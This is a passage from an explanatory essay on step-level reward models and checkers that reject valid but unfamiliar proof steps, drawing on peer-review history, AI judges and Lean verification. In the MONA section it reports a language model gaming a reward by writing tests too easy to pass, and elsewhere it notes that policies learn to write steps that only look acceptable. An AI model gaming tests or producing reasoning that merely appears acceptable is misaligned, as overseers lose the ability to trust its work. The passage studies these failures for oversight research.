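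Outcome rewards also penalize valid steps when a later mistake makes the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues used a process reward model to examine 3,000 solutions with wrong answers and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the solution. They also took competition questions that a policy had failed in all 32 attempts and let it continue from the correct openings of those attempts. For 8 of the 30 questions in the set, at least one continuation reached the right answer. An outcome reward does not reinforce such an opening when every attempt fails, and it makes the policy less likely to produce that opening again when a different attempt succeeds.

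## The case for rejecting a step the checker cannot follow

A checker that accepts every step it cannot follow will miss many mistakes. On ordinary problems, these mistakes usually do more harm than rejecting valid steps, though such rejections can eliminate a method from training. Whether to reject unfamiliar steps therefore depends on how many of them are valid and how much harm each kind of error does.

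### How often an unfamiliar step is right

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 steps using techniques its checker has rarely seen, and only 100 of them are valid. The checker cannot follow 80% of the valid steps and 95% of the invalid ones, or 80 valid and 855 invalid steps. A step it cannot follow therefore has an 8.6% chance (80/935) of being valid. If rejecting a step has no benefit or harm, accepting these steps does more good than harm only if the benefit of accepting a valid one is more than about 10.7 times (855/80) the harm of accepting an invalid one.

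Accepting a step the checker cannot follow is rarely worth the risk. One invalid step can ruin a proof, and rejecting a valid unfamiliar step may lose little, because a familiar method might have solved the same problem. A new method is worth more if the policy can reuse it on other problems, but the policy can also reuse an invalid method that the checker has accepted.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of the steps are valid. This checker fails to follow nearly every unfamiliar step, so its failure to follow one lowers the probability that the step is valid only from 10% to 8.6%.

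| Share of unfamiliar steps that are valid | Chance that a step the checker can't follow is valid | Accepting pays if a valid step is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 118 times the cost of an invalid one |
| 10% | 8.6% | 10.7 times |
| 50% | 46% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 88% | 0.13 times |

Which row applies depends on where the steps come from. The PRM800K labelers mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers. By contrast, few errors are known in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on proof-checking software, a sign error had led to three retractions by mid-November. All three papers were among the roughly 400 that came without code for the proof checker Lean, so the known failure rate in that group is under 1%. More errors may turn up, but a reader who gets stuck in one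 of these papers has much less reason to assume a mistake than a PRM800K labeler had.

The calculation supports not relying on a step, which is different from marking it wrong. A developer who gives no credit for any of the 935 steps loses the benefit of the 80 valid ones. Marking all 935 wrong also trains the policy to avoid the techniques those 80 steps use.

### The unusual arguments nobody retells

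Stories like those of Hilbert, Heaviside and Heegner make rejection look worse than it is, because people are more likely to retell a rejection when the argument turned out to be right. Suppose mathematicians reject 1,000 unusual arguments, of which 100 are valid, and historians write about 30 of the valid ones and 3 of the invalid ones. In those histories, 91% of the rejections are mistakes, but across all 1,000 the figure is 10%.

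People tend to remember a wrong argument only if experts first believed it. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) mentions Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions have different colors. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the error. The paper also cites a 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. The mistaken arguments that referees stopped are harder to list because most stay in private correspondence.

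Histories of famous cases leave out any valid method that a referee rejected and nobody rediscovered, so they can't show whether 1% or 30% of rejected unusual arguments were valid.

Kempe's proof also shows that a wrong argument can contain a valid new technique. He recolored maps by swapping two colors along a connected chain of regions. A single swap is sound, but at one point Kempe made two at once, and the first can break the conditions the second depends on. Heawood used single swaps to prove that five colors are enough, and the technique later helped to prove the four-color theorem. Labeling Kempe's whole proof wrong would have counted against the valid swaps too, whereas accurate step labels would have marked them correct and only the double swap wrong.

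### How referees and evaluators treat unfamiliar work

Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 technical referee reports. Referees rarely found a mistake that destroyed a proof. More often they reported a gap or a step they could not follow, and the author then tried to explain it. Authors often succeeded, and one referee wrote in the second round, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" Some authors withdrew their papers.

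When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, he kept sending Wiles questions about steps he could not follow. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw that took him about a year to repair. Katz had missed the same flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof, and he would have missed it again if he had accepted every step he could not follow. Marking all of those steps wrong would have caught the flaw, but most of the rejections would have been false.

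The referees check papers much as the base-rate argument would suggest. They skim parts that look routine and slow down where they would not know how to proceed, or where a technique seems too weak for the result. They also trust established authors more than new ones. An unconventional step therefore gets more attention, which helps a valid step if the referee has time to work through it. Interviewees spent eight to ten hours on a typical paper, and some mentioned 50 hours or more.

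One editor rejected papers that a referee still could not judge after several attempts, under the rule "three strikes and the author's out." Some papers never get a verdict. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they both believed was wrong, but they could not find a mistake. These are judgments about validity, since leading journals ask for separate opinions on a paper's importance. But Greiffenhagen did not measure how many of the rejected papers were correct.

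Mathematicians can also disagree about the validity of a short argument that they all understand. In 2013 Matthew Inglis and colleagues reported on such a case in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*. They asked 109 research mathematicians whether an unusual proof of a familiar fact, that the integral of 1/x is the logarithm of x, was valid. In outline, the proof starts from the formula for other powers,

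∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1)

which fails at k = −1 because it divides by zero. The proof then lets k approach −1. At x = 2 and k = −0.99, the right-hand side is 0.6956, close to the logarithm of 2, which is 0.6931. In the limit it equals the logarithm exactly. The left-hand side becomes the integral of 1/t only if one may take the limit inside the integral. That is allowed here, but it isn't allowed for every family of functions, and the proof does not explain why it works in this case.

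About a quarter of the mathematicians called the proof valid and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. The mathematicians who accepted it usually kept their verdict after the researchers showed them an objection other mathematicians had raised. Everyone knew the result was true, so they disagreed about how much justification a proof has to include. If a panel like this one labeled the steps, the labels would depend partly on who was on the panel. But the study used a single argument and had no conventional proof with an equally large gap for comparison, so it can't show whether the unusual approach made the mathematicians stricter.

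*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, a 2016 paper by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, found that medical researchers gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 researchers, who each scored 15 without knowing who had written them. The researchers judged the proposals' merit rather than their validity. A proposal was rated as more novel if more of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

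The random assignment makes it unlikely that the novel proposals got harsher evaluators by chance. But it could not vary a given proposal's novelty, so highly novel proposals may have been worse in other ways. Nobody carried out all 150 projects to see which would succeed. The evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so unfamiliarity was not the only reason for low scores. A proposal can't be invalid in the way a proof can, and a low score may be a reasonable forecast that an untried idea will probably fail. The experiment therefore supports the claim that experts mark down novelty, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

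### The dispute over the abc conjecture

One rejection in mathematics, concerning the abc conjecture of 1985, is still too recent to class with either the vindicated methods or the forgotten mistakes. The conjecture is about two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, their sum c, and the product d of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30 and c is much larger than d. According to the conjecture, such cases are rare, in the sense that for any exponent greater than 1, c is larger than d raised to that exponent only finitely many times.

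In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They use inter-universal Teichmüller theory, a large theory of his own that almost nobody else knew. Three months later, in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, O'Neil (2012) claimed that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians. In her view, convincing them is the author's job, and they have no duty to try to understand. This is a good reason for readers not to accept a result yet. But her standard makes whether an argument counts as a proof depend on its audience, even though the validity of its steps does not.

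Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, summarizes how the argument ends. The argument assigns each case a size h, called its height, and compares h with Nh, where N is large. If the two are equal up to a small error E, then Nh is at most h + E, so h is at most E/(N − 1). For example, if N = 11 and E = 20, h is at most 2. A bound of this kind on the height leads to the conjecture.

The number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018 to discuss the proof. They objected to the inference that yields the comparison, which goes from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The two heights come from separate copies of the same mathematical structure, each with its own scale. Scholze and Stix argued that putting them on a common scale introduces a factor large enough to make the inequality useless. As a rough analogy, a table that is 2 meters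 long is also 200 centimeters long, and someone who forgets the units can conclude that 2 equals 200.

Mochizuki answered that this was not his argument. In his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he treats the objections as "mathematical misunderstandings". His own institute's journal published the four papers in 2021. If the disputed inference is valid, most number theorists have falsely rejected the proof for years; otherwise, the journal falsely accepted it.

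The behavior of the two sides does not show which is right. Mochizuki describes a vicious cycle in which mathematicians won't study his papers seriously until they are confident the theory is correct, and can't understand its logic until they have studied the papers. This cycle would keep mathematicians from accepting a valid proof or refuting an invalid one. He also insists that the disputed logic is very simple. Greiffenhagen's interviewees warned that authors tend to make mistakes in the steps they find simple, because they see nothing there to explain.

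A more informative test began in 2024, when a group called LANA set out to express the theory in Lean. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, describes the group as neutral. Two members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led a project that checked a theorem of Scholze's in Lean. Another, Yuichiro Hoshi, is a colleague of Mochizuki's who explained the theory to the rest.

After more than a year and a half, the group was stuck at one point. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (March 2026), Topaz says the members could state the point precisely but could not tell whether it was a gap in the proof or a limit of their own understanding. Hoshi says many of them felt there was an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and he partly blames his own explanations.

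LANA's interim report in July described the obstacle more precisely. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, reads the report as confirming a gap where Scholze and Stix had found one, and concludes that the journal's refereeing failed. A commenter on Woit's post disagrees, quoting passages in which LANA accepts that Scholze and Stix's version of the comparison fails but argues that Mochizuki's strategy doesn't use that version. The strategy depends instead on a different compatibility condition, which LANA calls "not manifestly false" but has not been able to prove.

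If nothing like Mochizuki's approach can work, the step is beyond repair. A commenter on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* quotes Scholze as taking this stronger view in 2020. If an essential condition merely lacks a proof, the step is unjustified. Kiran Kedlaya, another member of LANA, thinks the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication and regards the theory's status as unresolved. Readers have good reason not to rely on the proof in either case, but only the first case justifies calling the step false.

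The more likely a checker is to follow a valid step, the more its failure to follow one counts against that step. LANA's failure is therefore much stronger evidence than an ordinary reader's. Suppose a group like this, with a specialist to explain the theory, would still get stuck 20% of the time if the step were valid, and always if it were invalid. Its failure would then lower the chance that the step is valid from 10% to about 2%, compared with 8.6% for the checker in the earlier calculation. The 20% is only an illustration, and a lower figure would make the evidence stronger.

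Mochizuki is writing his own Lean code. In April 2026 he said it recorded the logic of the final part of the theory but was still a skeleton and not ready for public release. Topaz notes that Lean checks logical consistency, while people have to judge whether the code expresses the right definitions and statements. Lean could therefore accept a skeleton that assumes the disputed condition.

A separate proof may settle the conjecture itself. On December 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it with the company's AI, Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported the next day that he had released the statements of the results and said the proofs would follow soon. Their proof would not show whether Mochizuki's inference is valid, because an invalid argument can reach a true conclusion.

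### Keeping the reasoning open to inspection

Some researchers would withhold reward from steps people can't follow, even if many of those steps are valid. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organization, made the general argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in 2022. They compare systems trained only on final results with systems built from steps that people can understand and supervise. Training on results can produce effective behavior that nobody understands. It also requires a trustworthy measure of success, which is hard to get for tasks such as long-range forecasts or policy advice, where the outcome may come too late to correct anything.

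Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels make a model's reasoning easier to inspect, because they reward the model for following a process that people endorse. Researchers call the performance lost by choosing a safer method an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe this tax as negative because step labels gave better results than outcome rewards in their experiments. But those experiments used high-school problems, so they could hardly have shown what is lost when labelers cannot follow valid steps.

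In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method with a clearer drawback. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards, including much later ones. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer considers how useful the action is likely to be later, but the policy gets no extra credit if the action turns out to work.

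In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed the tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests by themselves, and passing them later did not add to the reward for writing them. The model therefore had no incentive to make the tests easy, even if the overseer would not have noticed the problem.

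The same rule can block a valid new method. Suppose a policy can continue a proof with a conventional step, which leads to a finished proof 50% of the time, or an unfamiliar lemma, which leads to one 90% of the time. The overseer gives the conventional step an approval of 0.6 and the lemma 0.2. If the only other reward is 1 for a finished proof, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the lemma, 0.9 to 0.5. MONA favors the conventional step, 0.6 to 0.2, however often the lemma succeeds. Overseers can still approve methods they would never have found themselves, so MONA blocks only methods whose value they can't see in advance.

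Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because a strategy that earns high reward for reasons the overseer can't see may be a discovery or a way of cheating, and ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces both. Stuhlmüller and Byun likewise prefer to build on reasoning that people can supervise, even where training on outcomes might perform better.

But a checker's approval doesn't guarantee that people understand the reasoning. A policy can learn to write steps that only look acceptable, as policies did when they received process rewards for safe, uninformative steps. The written steps may also leave out what led the model to its answer.

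Rejecting valid steps that the checker cannot follow is easier to justify for actions than for proofs. If an AI system manages a company's accounts, an unexplained transfer can do damage before anyone learns what it was for. An unexplained lemma does no comparable damage if it is valid, and software can sometimes verify that it is. According to Raw Story, the Lean teams certified Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after Alpöge released it in November. Where such a check exists, a developer who rejects a valid step because nobody can follow it loses a correct result and gains only a proof that is easier to read.

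## Ways to keep valid unfamiliar steps from being rejected

Proof-checking software can't read ordinary written solutions, so people or AI judges have to check them. If a judge's false rejections are random, asking again will remove many of them. If the judge rejects a technique every time, the verdict has to be based on something other than the judge's impression, such as a counterexample, a correct answer or a formal proof.

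### Requiring an objection that someone can check

One remedy, which Sun used, is to require the judge to show an error before rejecting a step. The judge would then have to accept multiplying both sides of 2x + 3 = 7 by x, even if the step looks unusual, because every value of x that solves the original equation also solves the new one.

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used a judge of this kind on olympiad problems. The judge received the problem and a finished solution, but not the correct answer, and searched for concrete mathematical errors. It could reject a solution only for a specific error that changed the final answer, and could cite an omitted case only if it named the case. It could not reject a solution for being brief or not fully rigorous, and it had to pass doubtful solutions. The judge was the same small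 model that wrote the solutions, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B.

Of the solutions the two judges rejected, 96% and 97% had wrong answers. Combined with the other published rates, this implies that they rejected only about 0.5% and 0.2% of the correct solutions. But they also rejected just 12.5% and 8.8% of the wrong ones, so a correct solution was only 12 or 9 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one, depending on the judge.

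Even such a low false rejection rate could hide the systematic rejection of a rare technique. The instruction also can't stop a judge from inventing an error, and nobody checked the objections before using them in training.

Xu and colleagues train the model to make rejected solutions less likely, but they don't reward approved ones, because approval from such a judge means little. They scale the penalty by the share of approved solutions among 16 attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects all 16, the penalty is zero, which protects any new method among them. If 15 familiar solutions pass and the judge wrongly rejects the only new one, the penalty is 15/16 of its full size, so in this case the approach depends on the judge being right.

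With the olympiad judge, this training made little difference. The smaller model solved 75.3% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 74.4% after ordinary training on the same verdicts, and the larger model did slightly worse than with ordinary training. The results were much better on programming problems, where the checker ran a few public tests and a failed test always meant a faulty program. Given 512 attempts, the smaller model solved 67% of one set of problems, up from 51% before training, and could still solve 120 of the 122 problems it could solve before. Ordinary training lowered the figure from 51% to 49%. Training and testing used the same problems, but training used only the public tests. The programming results suggest that penalizing only proven failures can preserve a model's range of solutions.

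Developers can also check the checker's objections. DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing system that DeepSeek released in 2025, uses two judges. The first lists the problems in a proof and scores it. The second checks whether those problems exist and justify the score. In training, the first judge's reward depended on both the accuracy of its score and the second judge's assessment, so it gained less by inventing an error to support a score that happened to be right. The second judge's average rating of the objections rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

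Having a second judge review the first judge's objections helps a rare technique less when both judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the first judge objects to 80% of the technique's valid uses. If the second judge upholds a quarter of these objections, the false rejection rate falls to 20%. If the technique is just as unfamiliar to the second judge and it upholds 95% of them, the rate falls only to 76%. A second judge is most useful when the objection is a specific claim, such as that an equation fails for a particular value of x, because it can check the claim by substitution without understanding the technique.

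Some real gaps, like the one in Heegner's proof, produce no such claim, and this rule would let them pass.

### Asking more than once

A developer who asks a judge for several verdicts has to decide how to combine them. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* rejects a proof if any review reports an error, because errors in proofs are hard to find. If only one review in five notices a fatal mistake, a majority vote overrules it. The paper found that majority voting had almost no effect on accuracy, while rejecting on any objection caught many more flawed proofs. Its most efficient version reviews the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

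Repeated reviews also risk accumulating false rejections. If each review wrongly rejects 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, eight reviews together reject 57% of them (1 − 0.9⁸). The paper reports that the share of correct proofs accepted fell slightly for strong models and more for weak ones. In the method's defense, it argues that many of the apparent false rejections were right. It examines the objections to proofs labeled "correct" in a set of graded olympiad solutions and sorts them as follows.

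| Judge | Serious error that the graders missed | Typo or easily fixed error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 13 |

Only 2 of GPT-5's 20 objections were baseless, compared with 13 of the small Qwen model's 15. The defense therefore holds only for strong judges, and even then it depends on the grading standard, since a grader who forgives typos would count 11 of GPT-5's 20 rejections as false. The method's developers also did the review themselves, and they did not record whether the baseless objections fell on unusual proofs.

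The next table shows what eight independent reviews do to a technique, depending on how often a single review rejects its valid uses.

| One review rejects | Rejected if any review objects | Rejected if at least five object | Rejected if all eight object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.04% | almost never |
| 80% | almost always | 94% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote nearly eliminates occasional mistakes about a familiar technique, but it makes valid steps even more likely to be rejected when they use a technique the judge usually rejects. Requiring all eight reviews to object before rejecting a step protects valid steps of both kinds, unless the judge never accepts the technique. However, this rule also lets most invalid steps through. If each review independently catches 70% of invalid steps, all eight catch the same one only 6% of the time.

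Real reviews are less independent than the table assumes. In Kong and colleagues' test, eight passes by one judge rejected largely the same valid proofs. With this much overlap, rejecting a proof whenever any review objects adds fewer false rejections than the table suggests, but voting also removes fewer.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how far repetition can go. Two models each wrote 128 solutions to a problem and then scored their own solutions many times. The researchers averaged the scores and looked at pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. If the wrong solution scores at least as high with probability p, that probability splits into two parts:

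p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is squared bias, which is large when the judge consistently prefers the wrong solution. The second is variance, which is large when the order of the two solutions changes from one run to the next. If the judge prefers the wrong solution with probability p = 0.8, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.16. Averaging more scores makes the order steadier. If the judge's average score is higher for the wrong solution, p moves towards 1, the variance disappears and only bias is left. If it is higher for the correct solution, p moves towards 0.

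In the experiments, variance generally kept falling as the models did more scoring, while bias fell at first and then leveled off. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Even with the best scoring method, the models picked a correct solution about 14 percentage points less often than their 128 attempts contained one. The study ranked finished solutions and did not label steps, but a judge that always misreads a technique would produce this kind of bias.

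Changing the question reduced the judge's bias more than repeating the same question. The judge was less biased when it scored several solutions side by side than when it scored each alone, although groups of eight increased its bias on programming problems. Another option is to use a different checker, as the Open Proof Corpus did when a judge ticked "Out-of-Depth".

### Letting the answer overrule the step scores

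AlphaGo's search gave it evidence of where a move would lead, so it could play a move even when its model of human play rated that move as almost impossible. Similarly, for problems with a known answer, developers can accept a solution that reaches the correct answer even if its steps scored low.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) shows why checkers need safeguards against rejecting valid unfamiliar steps. It multiplies a process reward model's step scores within each solution and compares the products for correct and incorrect solutions. The products matched correctness fairly well on high-school competition problems. On two harder sets, many correct solutions had low products, although a long solution can have a low product without any single step scoring badly.

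The training method VeriGate samples a group of solutions to each problem. If some answers are right and some are wrong, it uses only the answers and ignores the process reward model's step scores. If all are right, nothing changes. If all are wrong, the step scores decide which parts of the solutions to reinforce. A solution that reaches the right answer by an unfamiliar method therefore never loses reward because of its step scores, even if the process reward model rejects that method every time.

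The protection ends when every attempt at a problem fails, which is common. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in one set and 83% in a harder one. A valid but unfinished new method is most likely to be among these failures.

Whether training then discourages an unfamiliar step depends on the scores of the later steps. For each step, VeriGate adds up the scores from that step to the end of the solution and compares the sum with the average for the group. Suppose two failed solutions have three steps each. One uses a familiar method and scores 0.9 on every step, so its sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9. The other starts with an unfamiliar step that scores 0.1, followed by two familiar steps that score 0.9 each, so its sums are 1.9, 1.8 and 0.9. The average of the six sums is 1.67, so the unfamiliar step is above average and training still reinforces it. But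 if the later steps also use the new method and score 0.1 each, the second solution's sums are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 against an average of 1.0, and training makes all three steps less likely.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang report that VeriGate raised average accuracy on six test sets by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. They did not count how many methods the models used.

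A second design always uses the step scores but limits their influence. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) rewards each solution for its answer and adds a bonus for its steps. The researchers subtract the average step score of the group's wrong solutions from each wrong solution's bonus, so wrong solutions gain nothing from their steps on average. Correct solutions keep their full bonus.

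This design is less favourable to a new method. In a group with two right and two wrong answers and a bonus weight of 0.5, each right answer is worth +1. If the steps of the familiar solution score 0.9 on average and those of the new one 0.2, the totals are 1.45 and 1.10, so training reinforces both. If every answer in the group is right, however, the scores for correctness cancel out and only the bonuses remain, at 0.45 and 0.10. The probabilities of all solutions must add up to 1, so the policy shifts towards the familiar method even though the new one also works. VeriGate would not favour either method in this case.

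On high-school competition problems, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues reached 74.9% accuracy with this bonus and 69.7% with answers alone. So step scores can help on average even when they discourage correct but unusual solutions.

Both designs share the weaknesses of outcome rewards. An answer can be right by luck, and Agrawal, Liu and Huang point out that rewarding answers reinforces every part of a correct solution equally, including shortcuts. Neither design helps with ordinary written proofs, because they have no separate answer that could be used to override a judge's verdict.

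### Testing a method on related problems

A method that works should help with similar problems. In the Pascal's triangle example, the formula b · 2^(s−1), from an obscure theorem, gives 8 for row 100. The simpler formula 2^s also gives 8 but is false in general, and a reward for the right answer can't distinguish the two. They give different answers to the same question about row 300, which is 100101100 in binary. Here s = 4 and b = 3, so the true formula gives 24 and the false one gives 16. A computer can list the row to find out which is right, so the theorem can be accepted even if no one recognizes it.

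Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, turned this idea into a way of scoring solutions:

1. Give a language model the original problem, one candidate solution and a related problem with a known answer.
2. Let the model try to solve the related problem, and repeat this many times.
3. Score the candidate by the share of attempts that succeed.

University mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems and up to two related problems for each. One of the 70 asks for a certain sum for a symmetry group called D₈. A correct solution shows that the sum equals the number of "left cells" of the group, which is 11,504. A wrong solution also shows that the sum equals the number of left cells, but then counts a different kind of object and answers 170. A related problem asks for the same sum for another group, E₇, and a model that copies the wrong solution will probably count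 the wrong objects again.

Each problem came with one solution by its author and nine by AI models, four of which were correct. Son and colleagues compared their method's scores with those of ordinary AI judges, using the same models and number of runs for both. With GPT-OSS-120B, the new method's top-ranked solution was correct 76% of the time, compared with 67% when the model judged directly.

The gains were largest for human-written solutions. The table shows how often the human solution and the average correct solution each scored higher than the average wrong one.

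| Model | Human solution, direct judging | Human solution, related problems | Average correct solution, direct judging | Average correct solution, related problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 83% | 81% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 74% | 83% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 90% |

When GPT-OSS-120B judged directly, it preferred the average correct solution on 81% of the problems but the expert's solution on only 49%. Direct judging was more favorable to correct solutions by AI models. Qwen3-235B scored 90% of those solutions above the average for their problem when it judged directly, compared with 52% when it worked on related problems instead.

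This is some of the better evidence that AI judges mark down correct work that doesn't look like their own, but it concerns presentation more than technique. The experts' solutions were often terse, and some were only sketches or references to published results, so a judge might have marked them down for missing steps.

Like the rollout labels described earlier, the test on related problems credits a method only if a model can use it. An unfamiliar method has a better chance here because the model gets a full worked example to imitate, while a completer gets only the opening of a solution. A model that can't follow the example will still fail, and a valid trick that fits only one problem may not help with others. The test also scores the whole solution, so it can't show which step was wrong.

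The related problems can't be so easy that the model solves them even when given a wrong solution to the original, or so hard that a correct one doesn't help. On easier contest problems, direct judging picked a correct solution 94% of the time and the new method 86%. Good related problems are also expensive. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each original problem with its variants and solutions. They got promising results with related problems that an AI model wrote, but AI models also supplied the answers and labels for that test.

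### Formal proof checking

A proof in Lean is code that spells out each inference. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, tests whether every inference obeys a fixed set of logical rules, none of which depends on how common a technique is. Lean would therefore accept a student's unusual step of multiplying both sides of 2x + 3 = 7 by x. It would reject cancelling x from both sides afterward unless the student first proved that x is not zero.

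The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of a proof that is hard for people to check step by step. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude, on November 20, 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean code had 17 million lines. A labeler who spent 30 seconds on each line, as in PRM800K, would need about 16 years without a break.

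The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
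- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument or find it natural. Torres notes that the checks don't explain the proof either. On the day of Alpöge's release, a human author also claimed to prove the hypothesis in a 940-page draft, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. The draft had no Lean code, so readers had to look for mistakes in the argument itself.

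Lean has also helped check a proof by a person. Scholze, a critic of Mochizuki's argument, had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Commelin's team used Lean to verify and simplify it "without fully understanding the proof", making only minor corrections.

The kernel is a program and can contain mistakes. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding its weak points. Lean's developers published reports on two rounds of bugs in August. Since October, Lean has come with four additional checkers. One has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent, and another is the same checker translated into a different programming language. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kernel bugs like these could let false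 proofs through, but there is no sign that they make Lean reject valid but unusual ones.

False rejections come from the translation into Lean, and a wrong statement is enough to cause one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject even a perfect proof of Fermat's theorem as a proof of it. A misstatement can also be too easy to prove, in which case Lean approves a proof of the wrong thing. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result.

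Checking a statement is easy when its terms are already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis the year before Alpöge's proof. By contrast, stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion thread that Rute (2025) began, one contributor argues that an ordinary referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of a lesser-known theorem matches the one in the paper.

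Mathlib covers widely used mathematics, so a proof by standard methods can rely on definitions and theorems that others have already checked. A new theory needs its own definitions and theorems, and people have to judge whether the definitions mean what the author intends. This takes effort even for willing experts, as the LANA group found with Mochizuki's theory.

The translation is getting much easier, however. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that in February it was difficult to get an AI model to translate a research paper, and the resulting code was extremely poor. He and a colleague still translated two papers within a month. By November the code was much better, and more than a dozen mathematicians in his field had verified papers of their own. Taylor had taken only about ten hours of Lean classes. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand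 says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code in eleven days, while a community project led by Kevin Buzzard had been working on the same task since 2024.

A developer who uses Lean to label steps still has to decide how to label a step when its translation fails. Suppose an AI model correctly translates 90% of valid steps that use common techniques but only 20% of those that use a rare one. If the developer labels every failure "wrong", the false rejection rate is 10% for common techniques and 80% for the rare one. Lean itself never rejects a valid proof, but valid steps are still rejected because the translator, instead of the judge, is unfamiliar with the technique.

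Lean can help keep valid unfamiliar steps from being rejected because it distinguishes false steps from unproved ones. A step is false if someone proves its negation. If nobody has proved the step or its negation, the writer can put a placeholder where the proof should be, and Lean still checks everything that depends on it. In Heegner's argument, a placeholder at the line about α would have let the later algebra pass and left one marked gap. A developer could then penalize only the steps proved false in Lean and leave unproved steps unlabeled until someone translates them.
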